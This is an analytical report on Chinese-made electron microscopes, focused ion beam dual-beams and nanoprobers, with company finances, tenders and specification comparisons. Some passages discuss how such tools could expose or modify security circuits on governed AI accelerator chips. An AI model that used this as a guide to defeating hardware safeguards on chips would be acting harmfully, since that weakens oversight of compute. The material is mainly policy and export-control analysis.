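An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Changchun built China's first TEM in 1958, and the Academy's instrument factory in Beijing followed with a first SEM in 1975. That factory became KYKY (中科科仪), which still sells SEMs alongside vacuum pumps and leak detectors. Once China opened to foreign trade, laboratories with enough money bought better microscopes from Japan, Europe and the United States. China stopped making TEMs, and KYKY competed mainly in simpler SEMs. This was still roughly the case in 2018, when *Science and Technology Daily* published its list of imported technologies.

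Several new makers have appeared since then, many with roots in the Academy or a university. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from their own announcements, which can make a product sound further along than it is. This matters because a microscope that only its designers can keep running adds little to China's capacity for failure analysis. A prototype works in its developer's laboratory. At a launch, the developer shows the machine in public and usually invites orders. A first sale requires a paying customer, and volume delivery means that the factory repeatedly ships the same model.

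The sources also differ in the penalties for false statements. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face fines and lawsuits under Chinese securities law, and so can the investment bank that sponsors the listing. A company risks little by calling its microscope a breakthrough at a launch event. Companies still write prospectuses to sell shares, so the figures in them deserve more trust than the promotional descriptions.

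| Product | Maker | Furthest stage documented | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory SEMs | CIQTEK | Volume delivery | Company, tender count |
| 120 kV TEM | CIQTEK | On offer in early 2026 | Company |
| 200 kV TEM (TEM-F200) | CIQTEK | Launch, October 2026 | State newspaper |
| 120 kV TEM (TH-F120) | Bioland | Launch, January 2024 | State media |
| 120 kV cryogenic TEM (TH-F120C) | Bioland | Launch, November 2026 | State media |
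| F6000 laboratory SEM | Huiran | In use at universities and companies | Promotional article |
| YF-1801 laboratory SEM | Yidon | Launch, 2023 | Company |
| Wafer-inspection SEM | Dongfang Jingyuan | Volume production | Prospectus |
| Wafer-measuring SEM | Dongfang Jingyuan | Batch orders | Prospectus |
| Wafer-measuring SEM | Huiran Microelectronics | In use on production lines | Interview with chairman |

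### CIQTEK's business

CIQTEK ranked highest among Chinese brands in Guanyan's count of 2025 SEM tenders. The company spun out of a magnetic-resonance laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in December 2016, and its first products were spectrometers for studying materials through their unpaired electrons. Wuxi Daily (2026) lists four current businesses: quantum and spin-resonance instruments, electron microscopes, gas-adsorption analysers, and tools that take measurements during drilling.

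CIQTEK has its headquarters in Hefei but builds its microscopes in Wuxi, near Shanghai. A subsidiary there, founded in October 2018, machines core parts and assembles complete instruments. According to Wuxi Daily, it can produce microscopes in volume. The newspaper's coverage of this local employer is celebratory, but CIQTEK has also hosted its Korean distributor's sales and service staff at the factory, which it would have little reason to do if it had only prototypes.

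The Shanghai exchange accepted CIQTEK's listing application on 10 December 2025, according to C114通信网's *证监会通过国仪量子科创板IPO注册* (2026), and trading began on 11 August 2026. Zhitong Finance's *A-share subscription* (2026), which summarizes the prospectus, reports revenue of 501 million yuan in 2024 and 666 million in 2025. It reports about 340 million for 2023, while 金融界's *明日申购！国仪公司发行价21.22元/股* (2026) reports about 400 million. Revenue therefore grew from 2023 to 2025 by about 96 percent using the first figure, or about 67 percent using the second.

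CIQTEK's losses shrank over the same period, from about 146 million yuan in 2023 to 86 million in 2024 and less than 6 million in 2025, according to Zhitong. The company expects its first annual profit in 2026 at the earliest.

The last of those losses appears smaller than CIQTEK's loss from ordinary business. The company's prospectus notice gives a 2025 loss of 0.05 yuan per share, based on the worse of the results with and without one-off items. The rounded figure is the same for the 360 million shares before the offering and the 400 million after it, so the loss must have been between 18 and 20 million yuan. One-off income, perhaps including government grants, must have offset 12 to 14 million of that. The loss from ordinary business is still small for a company of CIQTEK's size, and much smaller than two years earlier.

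CIQTEK's revenue comes from four businesses, so the total gives only an upper limit on microscope sales. If microscopes brought in between a third and a half of the 2025 total, at an average of 2 million yuan each, CIQTEK sold about 110 to 170 that year. Both the share and the price are guesses. The assumed price is lower than the 3.4 million yuan average for SEMs in Guanyan's count because Chinese brands are cheaper and CIQTEK's range includes simple models. In a profile mostly about microscopes, CIQTEK (2026) says it has delivered "hundreds of complete systems", which is consistent with the estimate but too vague to confirm it.

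CIQTEK's range includes SEMs with a tungsten filament (a heated wire, the cheapest electron source), field-emission SEMs, a high-speed SEM, a dual-beam and TEMs. The estimate would therefore include many machines that could not image a modern transistor. It would also make CIQTEK's sales equal to between a fifth and a third of the 534 SEMs in the tender count, although the count would miss the microscopes CIQTEK sold abroad or to private buyers.

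### Who buys from CIQTEK

According to Zhitong Finance, CIQTEK has delivered instruments to more than 80 of China's leading universities and more than 150 research institutes. Its foreign customers include Oxford, Cornell and the National University of Singapore. CIQTEK's US branch offers sales support and service to microscope users there.

Two of the Chinese customers listed, Harbin Institute of Technology and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear warheads, are on the US Entity List. Zhitong doesn't match customers to products, so either may have bought a spectrometer rather than a microscope. But the list shows that CIQTEK supplies institutions to which American instruments can't be exported without a licence. This is better evidence than a joint laboratory with USTC, because a false customer list could expose the company to legal action.

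The customers CIQTEK names include the display maker BOE, the battery maker CATL, the carmakers BYD and Chery, the solar manufacturer LONGi and the aircraft maker Chengfei. None is mainly a chipmaker. This suggests that CIQTEK's reputation so far rests on research and general industry, where users often need a good image of a battery electrode or a metal fracture and seldom have to find one bad transistor among billions. Chip factories may still buy from CIQTEK, since they often forbid their suppliers to name them.

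CIQTEK's choice of investors shows where it hopes to sell next. Huatai United Securities (2026), the sponsor of the offering, reports that CIQTEK reserved shares for four outside companies: Giga Force, Wintech's rival in Shanghai; an investment arm of BOE; a subsidiary of the chip designer GigaDevice; and an energy investor owned by Anhui province. The sponsor gave preference to customers and business partners that could help with testing performance, approving CIQTEK as a supplier, developing key products and buying equipment.

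Giga Force promised to invest up to 5 million yuan and agreed not to sell its shares for 12 months. It probably got less than it asked for, because the four companies together offered up to 80 million yuan and only about 45 million yuan's worth of shares remained after the allocations to employees and to the sponsor's affiliate. If CIQTEK reduced all four allocations in proportion, Giga Force received shares worth about 2.8 million yuan. Even the full 5 million would have bought less than 0.06 percent of the company.

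The stake is too small to give Giga Force control, and it is worth little to either side financially. It matters because it suggests that a commercial failure-analysis laboratory expects to work with a Chinese microscope maker. Unlike universities, Giga Force could give CIQTEK a steady flow of difficult chip samples, along with engineers who know how an imported microscope handles them. But the sponsor's criteria describe only what such an investor could do, and no purchase by Giga Force is documented.

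The offering raised 849 million yuan before costs and 723 million after them, and the latter is 62 percent of the 1.169 billion that CIQTEK had planned to spend. Raising the full amount would have required a price above 32 yuan per share, but the final price was 21.22 yuan and no institution bid more than 22.40. Investors still valued the company at almost 13 times its 2025 revenue. CIQTEK will have to drop or delay some projects, or pay for them in another way.

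Employees also appear to expect growth in microscopes. Zhang Wei, who runs the electron microscope division, committed 25.6 million yuan to the employees' share plan, according to Huatai United Securities. Only the chairman, He Yu, committed more.

### Transmission microscopes from CIQTEK and Bioland

CIQTEK presented its TEM-F200 at the national electron microscopy conference in Nanjing on 18 October 2026, ten weeks after its shares began trading. The microscope operates at 200,000 volts, in the range that chip laboratories commonly use for lamellae. CIQTEK already offered a 120,000-volt TEM in early 2026, but the higher voltage produces faster electrons, which pass more easily through dense material such as the metals in a chip.

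*Science and Technology Daily*, which had published the 2018 list, covered the launch in *国产200kV透射电镜实现量产交付* (吴, 2026). According to the headline, a Chinese 200 kV TEM has achieved volume delivery, but according to both the text and He Yu in the same article, the microscope is *ready* for volume delivery. The article gives no buyer, price or number of machines. 证券时报's *国仪公司发布200kV透射电镜 信息分辨率达0.1纳米* describes the event only as a release.

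The documents therefore show only that CIQTEK has launched a TEM. It may well have customers testing early machines, and a company that already builds SEMs in quantity is better placed than most to manufacture a TEM. But He Yu himself says the difficulty is getting the power supply, electron source, lenses, detectors and software to work together stably, and a conference demonstration can't show whether they will do so over months of daily use. Further evidence could come from CIQTEK's 2026 annual report, which it must publish by the end of April 2027, or sooner from tender awards.

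Bioland, the research institute in Guangzhou, introduced the TH-F120, a 120,000-volt TEM for general use, in January 2024. On 21 November 2026 it unveiled the TH-F120C, which keeps samples frozen so that biologists can study proteins and viruses. Its partners were Guangzhou Laboratory and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Global Times' *China unveils homegrown 120kV cryo-electron microscope built on HarmonyOS, breaking foreign monopoly* (2026) reports that the TH-F120C team finished and calibrated a prototype and demonstrated several uses. At the launch, the team showed six sets of images, ranging from rows of atoms to virus particles. These are good evidence that the microscope works, but the article mentions no sale. It also quotes Xu Tao, a member of the Academy, who warned that advanced instruments need manufacturing and a market as well as laboratory prototypes.

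State media had already announced the end of the foreign monopoly when the TH-F120 appeared. The new claim is true only in a narrow sense, for microscopes that handle frozen samples at this voltage. The Global Times article also says the high-voltage supply provides up to 10 amperes, which can't be right, because at 120,000 volts that would be 1.2 megawatts. The beam in an electron microscope carries millionths of an ampere or less, so the reporter probably left out "micro" or confused two power supplies. Nothing suggests that Global Times made up this microscope, but its numbers need checking against a data sheet.

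Bioland reports that it developed the TH-F120C's electron source, power supplies, camera and sample stage itself. This matters for failure analysis because a microscope for chips needs most of the same parts. The TH-F120C itself is of little direct use, since chips don't need freezing and 120,000 volts is low for the purpose.

### Smaller makers of laboratory SEMs

Huiran (惠然科技), based in Jiangsu province, makes a field-emission SEM called the F6000, but the evidence about it is weak. According to a promotional article on 中华网, several universities and materials companies use it, including to find faults in chip packages, but the article doesn't name them. In August 2026 Jiangsu gave the F6000 the title of "first unit" equipment, which Huiran treats as proof that the microscope is among the best. The title shows that provincial officials examined the product. Under Chinese industrial policy,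 though, this label is for new equipment that has no sales record yet and needs help winning its first customers, so it also suggests that few F6000s are in use.

Yidon started in April 2022 at an Academy institute in Suzhou that specialises in biomedical engineering. It launched its first field-emission SEM, the YF-1801, in 2023 with support from the science ministry's instrument programme, according to Yidon Technologies (2026). The founders had built microscopes before and probably brought much of the design with them, since one year is very little time to design such an instrument from scratch. A model with finer resolution followed in 2025. In early 2026 Yidon raised more capital, moved into a larger factory and launched a desktop field-emission SEM, an instrument that adds an argon ion beam, and software that lets an AI agent operate the microscope.

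The profile lists launches and funding rounds but no sales figures or customers. Investors funded the company at least twice, which suggests that people with access to its accounts saw some promise. They may have been counting on government demand for Chinese instruments as much as on the microscopes.

ZEPTools (泽攸科技), in Guangdong, entered the market at the cheaper end. It makes desktop SEMs and specialised holders that heat, stretch or electrify a sample inside other makers' TEMs. It sells the holders to users of imported microscopes, so it can earn money from foreign TEMs without having to displace them.

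### SEMs for chip factories

Chip factories use a different type of SEM to check wafers during production. An operator in a laboratory examines a small sample to find out what went wrong. On a production line, a robot loads a whole wafer, up to 30 centimetres across, and the machine measures the same features at each programmed point, then returns the wafer undamaged for the next step. The machine usually produces measurements, such as the average width of a line, and the factory adjusts its process if they drift.

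The most important type is the critical-dimension SEM, or CD-SEM. Engineers judge it by how sharp its images are, how closely repeated measurements agree and how many wafers it handles per hour. Improving one often makes another worse. Wang Zhigang, chairman of Huiran Microelectronics, told 集微网 (2026) that an error of 10 nanometres was tolerable when lines were 1,000 nanometres wide, but that at 100 nanometres the error had to be 1 nanometre or less. A new machine must also give the same readings as the foreign ones already on the production line, or the factory can't compare wafers measured on different machines.

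A desktop SEM only has to satisfy its owner, but factories test new CD-SEM suppliers for a long time because a CD-SEM that measures wrongly could lead them to ruin thousands of chips. Wang says foreign makers lead by more than 40 years of accumulated experience and admits that a Chinese company might not be able to build the machine even with the drawings.

Dongfang Jingyuan (东方晶源) of Beijing has the best-documented progress. Zhitong Finance's *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's IPO has been inquired* (2026) summarises the prospectus with which the company hopes to raise 2.5 billion yuan. Its machines are at three different stages:

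- An inspection SEM that searches wafers for defects has been in volume production for more than five years and continues to win new customers.
- The latest CD-SEM has batch orders from an unnamed "customer G", as does an SEM that takes a closer look at defects other machines have found.
- A high-voltage SEM is on the market, but customers are still verifying that it works in production.

Batch orders are stronger evidence than a product launch, because a factory normally tests one machine before it orders several. But the orders don't show whether the factory has accepted the machines or how advanced its chips are. In Dongfang Jingyuan's own tests, its products were comparable to mainstream foreign equipment, but that equipment may be of a kind that the leading factories replaced years ago.

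Its finances are much weaker than CIQTEK's. Revenue, which includes sales of software for chip manufacturing, rose from 191 million yuan in 2023 to 375 million in 2024, then fell to 317 million in 2025. The company lost 478 million yuan in 2025, about 1.5 yuan for every yuan of sales, and its liabilities rose from 52 to 82 percent of its assets in one year. It warns in its prospectus of a possible cash shortage if growth is weak, customers pay late or banks lend less. The exchange was still asking questions about the application in July 2026. If the listing fails, the company, which has the longest record of any maker in this field, may need a rescue from the state or its customers.

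Huiran Microelectronics, which overlaps with Huiran in name and products, makes a similar range but discloses less. According to a company interview in 集微网, its machines run stably on production lines at factories that use mature processes, but it has only reached detailed technical discussions with advanced factories. In August 2026 it was about to launch one CD-SEM for production at the 22-nanometre generation and another for research at 14 nanometres. Wang also described AI software that turns a single fast scan into an image almost as clear as the average of 64 scans. The company estimates that this could make the measuring step more than ten times as productive. The software could work well for lines that all look alike, but it would be riskier in failure analysis, where software trained on normal structures might smooth away the abnormal detail the engineer needs to see.

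Jingce (精测电子), a listed company from Wuhan, worked in display-panel testing before expanding to wafers. Its Shanghai subsidiary makes its electron-beam machines. Jingce has the same legal liability for its published accounts as the other companies, but its total revenue is a poor guide to its SEM sales because displays make up a large part of its business.

None of these production machines can replace a laboratory microscope, because they image the surface of unfinished wafers and can't cut into a packaged chip. But a CD-SEM depends on very accurate positioning and automatic imaging, as do the chip-imaging SEMs that the United States has controlled since 2024. The makers of wafer-measuring SEMs would therefore probably be better prepared than most makers of laboratory microscopes to build a Chinese version of the controlled machine, though there is no public sign that any of them has tried.

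## Chinese-made focused ion beam and nanoprobing tools

An electron microscope can show a security circuit only after the circuit is exposed. On an advanced chip, this is mostly done with a focused ion beam, which can also alter the circuit. Measuring the circuit's transistors one at a time requires a nanoprober. Fewer Chinese companies make these tools than make SEMs. CIQTEK has sold a dual-beam system, which combines a focused ion beam with an SEM, since at least 2024, but no Chinese nanoprober is publicly known.

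### Inside an ion column

The column of a FIB produces the ions and focuses them. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (Höflich, Hobler and colleagues, 2023) traces the most common ion source in FIBs to work on spacecraft thrusters. In this source, a film of liquid gallium coats a sharp needle. A strong electric field pulls the gallium at the tip into a tiny cone, and ions break away from the cone's point. Gallium is suitable because it melts just above room temperature and hardly evaporates in a vacuum.

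A good ion source is bright, which means it emits a large current from a small area in nearly a single direction. Brightness is *B* = *I* / (*A*Ω), where *I* is the current, *A* is the area of the source and Ω is the solid angle into which the ions fly. The source also has to be steady, because the beam cuts unevenly if the current changes during a cut. A liquid-metal tip can pulse or throw off droplets.

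Electric lenses then focus the ions. Electron microscopes mostly use magnetic lenses, but magnets bend heavy ions too weakly, so a company that makes SEMs can't simply reuse its lens design. The ions leave the source with slightly different energies, and a lens focuses each energy at a slightly different distance. A difference of 5 electronvolts (eV), for example, is 0.017 percent of the energy of a 30,000 eV beam but 1 percent of a 500 eV beam, so slow beams blur much more. Engineers still want a slow beam for the final cut, because slower ions don't penetrate as far and do less damage. Höflich and colleagues identify beams below 2,000 eV as the main area where FIBs fall short of what users want.

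They add that commercial FIBs don't routinely correct this blur, and that better lenses usually bring only small gains because the source sets the limits. This should help newcomers, because a column of conventional design can come fairly close to the best gallium machines if it has a good source, though no lens can make up for a poor one.

Other electrodes centre the beam, correct its shape, sweep it across the chip and push it aside when it shouldn't be cutting. The stage that holds the chip must also stay still. If it drifted by 1 nanometre a minute, a ten-minute final cut would end up 10 nanometres off, which is the thickness of the thinnest lamellae. The operator can take new images to correct for drift, but imaging with the ion beam also removes material.

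The last major part is the gas supply, which releases gas through a fine needle beside the spot where the beam lands. The beam breaks up the gas molecules, leaving metal or insulator on the surface. If too little gas arrives, the beam cuts into the chip instead of adding material to it.

### Gallium and xenon

Plasma FIBs take their ions from an ionized gas, usually xenon. They deliver far more current than gallium FIBs but can't focus it as finely, as Höflich and colleagues show in a comparison of ion sources.

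| | Liquid metal, usually gallium | Plasma, usually xenon |
|---|---|---|
| Highest current (nanoamperes) | 100 | 2,500 |
| Finest resolution (nanometres) | 2 to 2.8 | 20 to 100 |
| Typical work | Precise cuts, cross-sections | Removing large volumes |

A xenon beam with 25 times the current of a gallium beam could do in about half an hour what would take gallium 12 hours, but it is too coarse for the final cut through a modern transistor. Thermo Fisher Scientific's Chinese-language data sheet, *Helios 5 PXL PFIB Wafer DualBeam*, describes a xenon machine that handles whole wafers. The machine strips a chip's layers evenly over a wide area and exposes deep structures, such as those in stacked memory. Xenon is also better for factories because it is chemically inert, whereas stray gallium changes how silicon conducts.

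CIQTEK's known dual-beams use gallium, and it is unclear whether any Chinese company sells a xenon FIB. A laboratory could reach a security circuit with a gallium beam alone if it knew where the circuit was. To search for the circuit under a large area of wiring, it would need a xenon FIB or slower methods such as polishing and chemical etching.

### CIQTEK's DB500 and DB550

By May 2024, CIQTEK's catalogue *Scanning Electron Microscope (SEM)* listed a dual-beam called the DB500. By October 2024 the company was showing the DB550, which seems to have replaced the DB500, since the web address of the *FIB-SEM* product page still contains the older name. How the two models differ is unclear.

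According to CIQTEK (2024), the DB550 prepared samples in front of visitors at the national electron microscopy conference in Dongguan. The company chose the samples, but this is still better evidence than a brochure because specialists could watch the machine work. A TEM called the TH-F120 stood beside the DB550. Bioland had launched a microscope with that name in January, so the 120,000-volt TEMs that CIQTEK and Bioland offer are probably the same instrument or closely related.

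CIQTEK calls the DB550's ion column "Chengying" and says it controls the column's whole design and manufacture, but that doesn't establish who makes the gallium source inside. CIQTEK's brochure *DB550 Focused Ion Beam* lists a source life of at least 1,000 hours and says the beam can run for 72 hours without interruption. Fujian University of Technology set the same two minimums in its dual-beam requirements, so CIQTEK is promising what at least one buyer expects of an imported machine. At 4,100 hours of use a year, the rate estimated above for Wintech's FIBs, a DB550 would need up to four new sources a year.

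The company also developed the manipulator and the gas system. The manipulator is a needle driven in three directions by piezoelectric crystals, which change length slightly under a voltage. It is accurate to 10 nanometres or better. The gas system can heat its chemicals to 90 degrees Celsius and holds the temperature to within 0.1 degrees, because a warmer chemical gives off more gas.

A single machine with these parts can make a lamella from start to finish. The operator deposits a strip of platinum to protect the surface, cuts away the material on both sides of the chosen spot, and frees most of the slice from the chip. The operator then welds the slice to the needle with deposited metal, cuts the last connection, lifts the slice out, welds it to a copper holder and thins it. CIQTEK's brochure illustrates each step. All the chips it identifies by generation are 28-nanometre, a technology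 that factories introduced around 2011. These chips have flat transistors instead of the upright fins of later generations.

In September 2025 the company added a version for 8-inch (200-millimetre) wafers. CIQTEK (2025) says it supports advanced chip production, but factories make advanced chips on 12-inch wafers, which wouldn't fit. The stage travels 150 millimetres, so the operator presumably has to rotate an 8-inch wafer to reach all of it. This version should suit factories that make older kinds of chips, such as power electronics. Wafer size hardly matters to someone studying a single finished processor.

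### The 5-nanometre sample

CIQTEK's most important claim about the DB550 is that it can prepare TEM samples from a 5-nanometre chip. The company describes the test in an undated article that was online by May 2026. The operators removed most of the material with a strong beam, thinned the slice with a low-voltage one, and moved it to a TEM. According to the company, the images showed intact fins, sharply defined thin films around them, and no detectable amorphisation of the silicon, meaning the ions had not visibly disordered its crystal structure.

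This is roughly the right kind of chip for the question about AI accelerators, because Nvidia's H100 is made with a process from the same family. The result is also believable, because gallium dual-beams from other makers do this work routinely and a machine with the DB550's specifications should be able to do it too.

The article leaves out most of what an engineer would need to judge the result, including which chip was used, which TEM took the images, how thick the slice was and how many attempts failed. CIQTEK did not launch its own 200,000-volt TEM until October 2026, so it probably used either an imported TEM or the weaker TH-F120. Phones have contained 5-nanometre processors since 2020, so the test isn't evidence that CIQTEK works with a Chinese factory that can make such chips.

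The most serious omission is the thickness of the slice. If the slice runs across the fins, the TEM's beam passes along their length, and even a fairly thick slice can give a clean image because each fin is straight and looks much the same all the way through. A defect that occupies only a few nanometres of one fin would not be visible in such a slice. An image of intact fins therefore doesn't prove that the DB550 can cut a slice thin enough to show a single fault. Because a modern chip has billions of fins, the image also doesn't prove that the tool can place the cut on one chosen transistor.

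The article's claim of "zero amorphization" also overstates the result. Gallium ions always disorder some silicon at the surface they cut, and a slow beam only makes the damaged layer thinner. "No detectable" damage could be accurate if the layer was too thin to see in those images. CIQTEK also puts the spacing between fins at a few nanometres, when in 5-nanometre chips it is closer to 25 or 30. This marketing error is weak evidence about the machine, but it suggests that no process engineer checked the text.

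No laboratory outside CIQTEK is known to have repeated the test, and a web search finds only the company's own account of it. A customer may have repeated it without publishing the result, since chip companies rarely publish how they prepare samples. Giga Force, the failure-analysis company that bought shares in CIQTEK's listing, could run a much more convincing trial by cutting lamellae through ten specified transistors and reporting the thickness and success rate.

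Foreign makers are still advancing. Thermo Fisher has installed several of its Optis dual-beam systems for the semiconductor industry, according to AZoM's *Thermo Fisher Scientific Continues Semiconductor Lab-to-Fab Innovation with Multiple Installations of Optis™* (2026). The newest chips use stacked channels instead of fins, and CIQTEK has not reported a similar test on that structure.

### Sales abroad

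The best evidence that the DB550 works for outside users comes from South Korea, where CIQTEK installed one at the electron microscopy centre of an organisation called GSEM. CIQTEK trained the centre's staff in everything from sample preparation to data analysis. The company promises results from the centre, but none are known yet.

A Korean laboratory can buy from Hitachi, Zeiss or Thermo Fisher without an export licence problem, and it isn't under pressure from Chinese procurement rules to choose CIQTEK. A purchase by a Korean laboratory would be a stronger endorsement than one by a Chinese university. But CIQTEK calls its arrangement with GSEM a collaboration and doesn't mention a price, so GSEM may have received the machine cheaply or on loan.

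Two distributors also offer the DB550 outside China. SciMed lists it in Britain on *CIQTEK FIB-SEM DB550*, and JH Technologies lists it in California on *DB550 FIB-SEM (Focused Ion Beam SEM)*, which recommends it for semiconductor failure analysis. Neither page mentions a sale. The number of dual-beams CIQTEK has sold is unknown because its published revenue doesn't separate them from its other microscopes.

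### Other ion-beam makers

Yidon Technologies, the Suzhou start-up, sells a different kind of dual-beam, which combines an SEM with an argon ion beam. It introduced what it calls the world's first such machine in 2024, and followed it with the ABSEM 200MA in early 2026. Using argon avoids contaminating the sample with gallium. Yidon doesn't say whether the beam is finely focused, but a broad beam seems more likely, because the company promotes the ABSEM 200MA for "ultra-large-scale material analysis". A broad argon beam can polish a large area, which is useful for examining a battery electrode or a chip package, but it can't cut out one transistor.

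CIQTEK is the only Chinese company with good public evidence of a focused ion beam suitable for failure analysis, but others may have one. Jingce already supplies electron-beam machines to chip factories, so a dual-beam would be a natural product for it. A web search finds no product page for one, but Jingce could be developing it with a single factory and have no reason to advertise. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences may also have built ion columns for research that never became products.

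### Nanoprobers

A web search found only foreign nanoprobers. Hitachi High-Tech's *Nano-probing System* describes the NP8000, an SEM with built-in probes for 5-nanometre and later generations of chips. Thermo Fisher Scientific sells the SEM-based nProber IV and the touch-based Hyperion II.

One search that found no Chinese nanoprober is weak evidence that none exists. The market is small, and a maker could sell to two or three chip factories without a public website. However, Chinese microscope companies usually publicize their instruments early and prominently, sometimes when they have only a prototype. A company with the country's first nanoprober would also benefit from the price preference in public tenders and from official titles such as "first unit". The lack of a known announcement therefore makes it unlikely that a finished product is on general sale, but it is much weaker evidence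 against a laboratory prototype.

CIQTEK already has some of the technology needed for nanoprobing, since its DB550 combines a low-voltage SEM with a precise moving needle. However, that needle is for lifting out samples, and measuring a transistor takes at least three needles, one for the gate and two for the contacts where current enters and leaves. Each tip must be fine enough to touch one contact without touching its neighbour, and must stay there throughout the measurement. Standard probing systems often lack position sensors accurate to a nanometre on every axis, so operators have to watch the tips as they land, and a small mistake can ruin both the chip and the needle tip.

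ZEPTools has experience relevant to nanoprobing because it makes holders that apply voltages to samples inside TEMs. Makers of ordinary probe stations are further from making a nanoprober, because their needles land on metal pads tens of micrometres wide, under an optical microscope. These stations can test a whole circuit through its pads but can't reach a single transistor in a processor.

If Hitachi and Thermo Fisher stopped supplying China, laboratories there would for now have no known domestic nanoprober to buy instead. They could still use the nanoprobers they own, and electron-beam imaging can show some faults without needles. The loss would make diagnosis slower and less certain, especially for a weak transistor that looks normal in every image.

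### Changing a circuit

Making a lamella destroys the chip, so damage to the rest of it doesn't matter. Circuit modification leaves much less room for error because the chip has to work afterwards. The operator usually thins the silicon from the back, finds a buried wire, cuts it without damaging the wires around it, and may then deposit a new, insulated metal connection. The beam has to stop at the right depth. A chip's designers can use their own layout files to find the wire, while an attacker would first have to work out which wire to cut.

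CIQTEK has published a good deal about sample preparation with the DB550, but its brochure doesn't list circuit modification among the machine's uses for chips. This matters for a governed accelerator because sample preparation helps someone study a protective mechanism, while circuit modification could be used to disable it. The DB550 can cut and can deposit platinum, which might be enough for a simple change to an old chip with wide wires. Modifying a dense chip also requires reliable insulation and gases that remove one material much faster than another. CIQTEK mentions a choice of gases but doesn't name any of that kind.

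The omission doesn't show that the DB550 can't do the work, since customers may have tried it without telling anyone. Chinese engineers do modify circuits on other machines. Shanghai Jiao Tong University offers circuit repair on its German dual-beam, and Wintech sells circuit modification, probably also on imported FIBs. It is unclear how small the wires are in these jobs and how many chips still work afterwards. Designers of governed chips would learn far more from a test in which a DB550 rerouted a signal on a working 5-nanometre processor than from another image of intact fins.

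## Chinese and imported tools compared by specification, tender and use

No outside laboratory is known to have tested CIQTEK's DB550 dual-beam side by side with an imported machine. The next best evidence is data sheets, which list the performance a maker is willing to promise, and tenders, which list the performance a buyer expects to find on the market.

On these figures, Chinese dual-beams and TEMs come close to mid-range imports. The gap is probably wider in automation, elemental analysis and reliability, which matter a great deal in a busy chip laboratory. Chinese makers publish few numbers on these.

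### The headline figures

Chinese universities' equipment pages show what buyers have been able to import. Westlake University's *聚焦离子束-电子束双束电镜-飞行时间二次离子质谱联用系统(FIB-SEM-TOF-SIMS)* describes a Helios 5 UX dual-beam from Thermo Fisher, and Changzhou University's *赛默飞 Talos F200S 型透射电子显微镜* describes a 200,000-volt TEM from the same company. Thermo Fisher Scientific also publishes documents on newer dual-beams. *Helios 6 HD FIB-SEM* (2023) is the data sheet of a model for chip laboratories, and *Advanced features of the Scios 3 FIB-SEM* covers a general-purpose line. The Henan tender of November 2023 covered a simpler 200,000-volt TEM as well as the 300,000-volt one mentioned earlier.

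Makers quote several kinds of resolution for a TEM. Information resolution is the finest detail that reaches the image, though interpreting it may take calculation. Point resolution is the finest detail a viewer can read directly off the image. In scanning mode, the microscope sweeps a focused beam across the slice, much as an SEM does, and the resolution depends mainly on the beam's spot size. Resolution is given in nanometres (nm), and smaller values are better. A higher ion current, measured in nanoamperes (nA), cuts faster.

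| Instrument or requirement | Date | Main figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIQTEK DB550, dual-beam | Shown October 2024 | Ion beam 3 nm, up to 65 nA; electron image 0.9 nm | CIQTEK |
| Zeiss Crossbeam 350, dual-beam | Bought August 2022 | Ion beam 3 nm, up to 100 nA; electron image under 0.9 nm | Westlake University |
| Helios 5 UX, dual-beam | Bought January 2023 | Ion beam 2.5 nm; electron image 0.6 nm | Westlake University |
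| Helios 6 HD, dual-beam | Data sheet, October 2023 | Ion beam 2.5 or 4 nm, depending on method; electron image 0.6 nm | Thermo Fisher Scientific |
| Scios 3C and 3S, dual-beams | Current models | Ion beam up to 65 nA (3C) or 100 nA (3S) | Thermo Fisher Scientific |
| Fujian dual-beam requirement | About 2025 | Ion beam 2.5 nm, up to 100 nA; electron image 0.6 nm | Fujian University of Technology |
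| Bioland TH-F120C, 120 kV TEM | Launched November 2026 | Information 0.23 nm | Global Times |
| CIQTEK TEM-F200, 200 kV TEM | Launched October 2026 | Information 0.10 nm; point 0.25 nm | 吴 |
| Talos F200S, 200 kV TEM | Undated | Information 0.12 nm; scanning 0.16 nm | Changzhou University |
| Henan 200 kV TEM requirement | November 2023 | Information 0.12 nm; point 0.23 nm; scanning 0.16 nm | Henan Government Procurement |
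| Henan 300 kV corrected TEM requirement | November 2023 | Lattice lines 0.050 nm; scanning 0.053 nm | Henan Government Procurement |

CIQTEK's DB550 has the same resolution as the Zeiss machine, and its TEM-F200 has a finer information resolution than the Talos. But each maker decides how to measure its own figures, and buyers ask for much more than resolution.

### How the DB550 would fare in Fujian

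Fujian University of Technology drew up two versions of its dual-beam requirements, both undated but apparently from about 2025. The stricter version requires the resolution of a Helios, and the looser version requires that of the Crossbeam 350.

| Requirement | Stricter version | Looser version | DB550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion-beam resolution at 30 kV | 2.5 nm | 3 nm | 3 nm |
| Highest ion current | 100 nA | 100 nA | 65 nA |
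| Electron image at 15 kV | 0.6 nm | 0.9 nm | 0.9 nm |
| Electron image at 1 kV | 1.5 nm | 1.7 nm | 1.6 nm |
| Tilt of the stage | −15° to 90° | −15° to 90° | −10° to 70° |
| Separate gas injectors | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum life of ion source | 1,000 hours | 1,500 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Software for making lamellae | AutoTEM | AutoTEM | CIQTEK's own |

The DB550 would fail seven of these eight demands in the stricter version and five in the looser one. It meets some other demands, such as the 110-millimetre stage travel.

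Some of the shortfalls would hardly affect the work. A trench that takes 20 minutes to mill at 100 nA would take about 31 minutes at 65 nA, and Thermo Fisher still sells a model limited to 65 nA. The narrower tilt range looks sufficient for an ordinary lamella, because the procedure in Thermo Fisher's *Unlocking TEM preparation precision, efficiency, and robustness* tilts the chip to only 52 degrees.

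The single gas injector is also standard on the Helios 6 HD. Having only one would be a real handicap for circuit modification, which can require several gases, because the operator would presumably have to change the supply partway through. SciMed, CIQTEK's British distributor, names circuit modification as a use for the DB550 but gives no example.

The software requirement is the hardest for competitors to meet. AutoTEM is a Thermo Fisher product, and the looser version marks it with a star, which in Chinese tenders usually means that every bid must meet the condition. Taken literally, this would exclude Zeiss and also CIQTEK, even though CIQTEK meets both resolution requirements. That makes it less likely that the university relaxed the resolution to let a second foreign company compete, as suggested earlier, unless it was willing to accept equivalent software.

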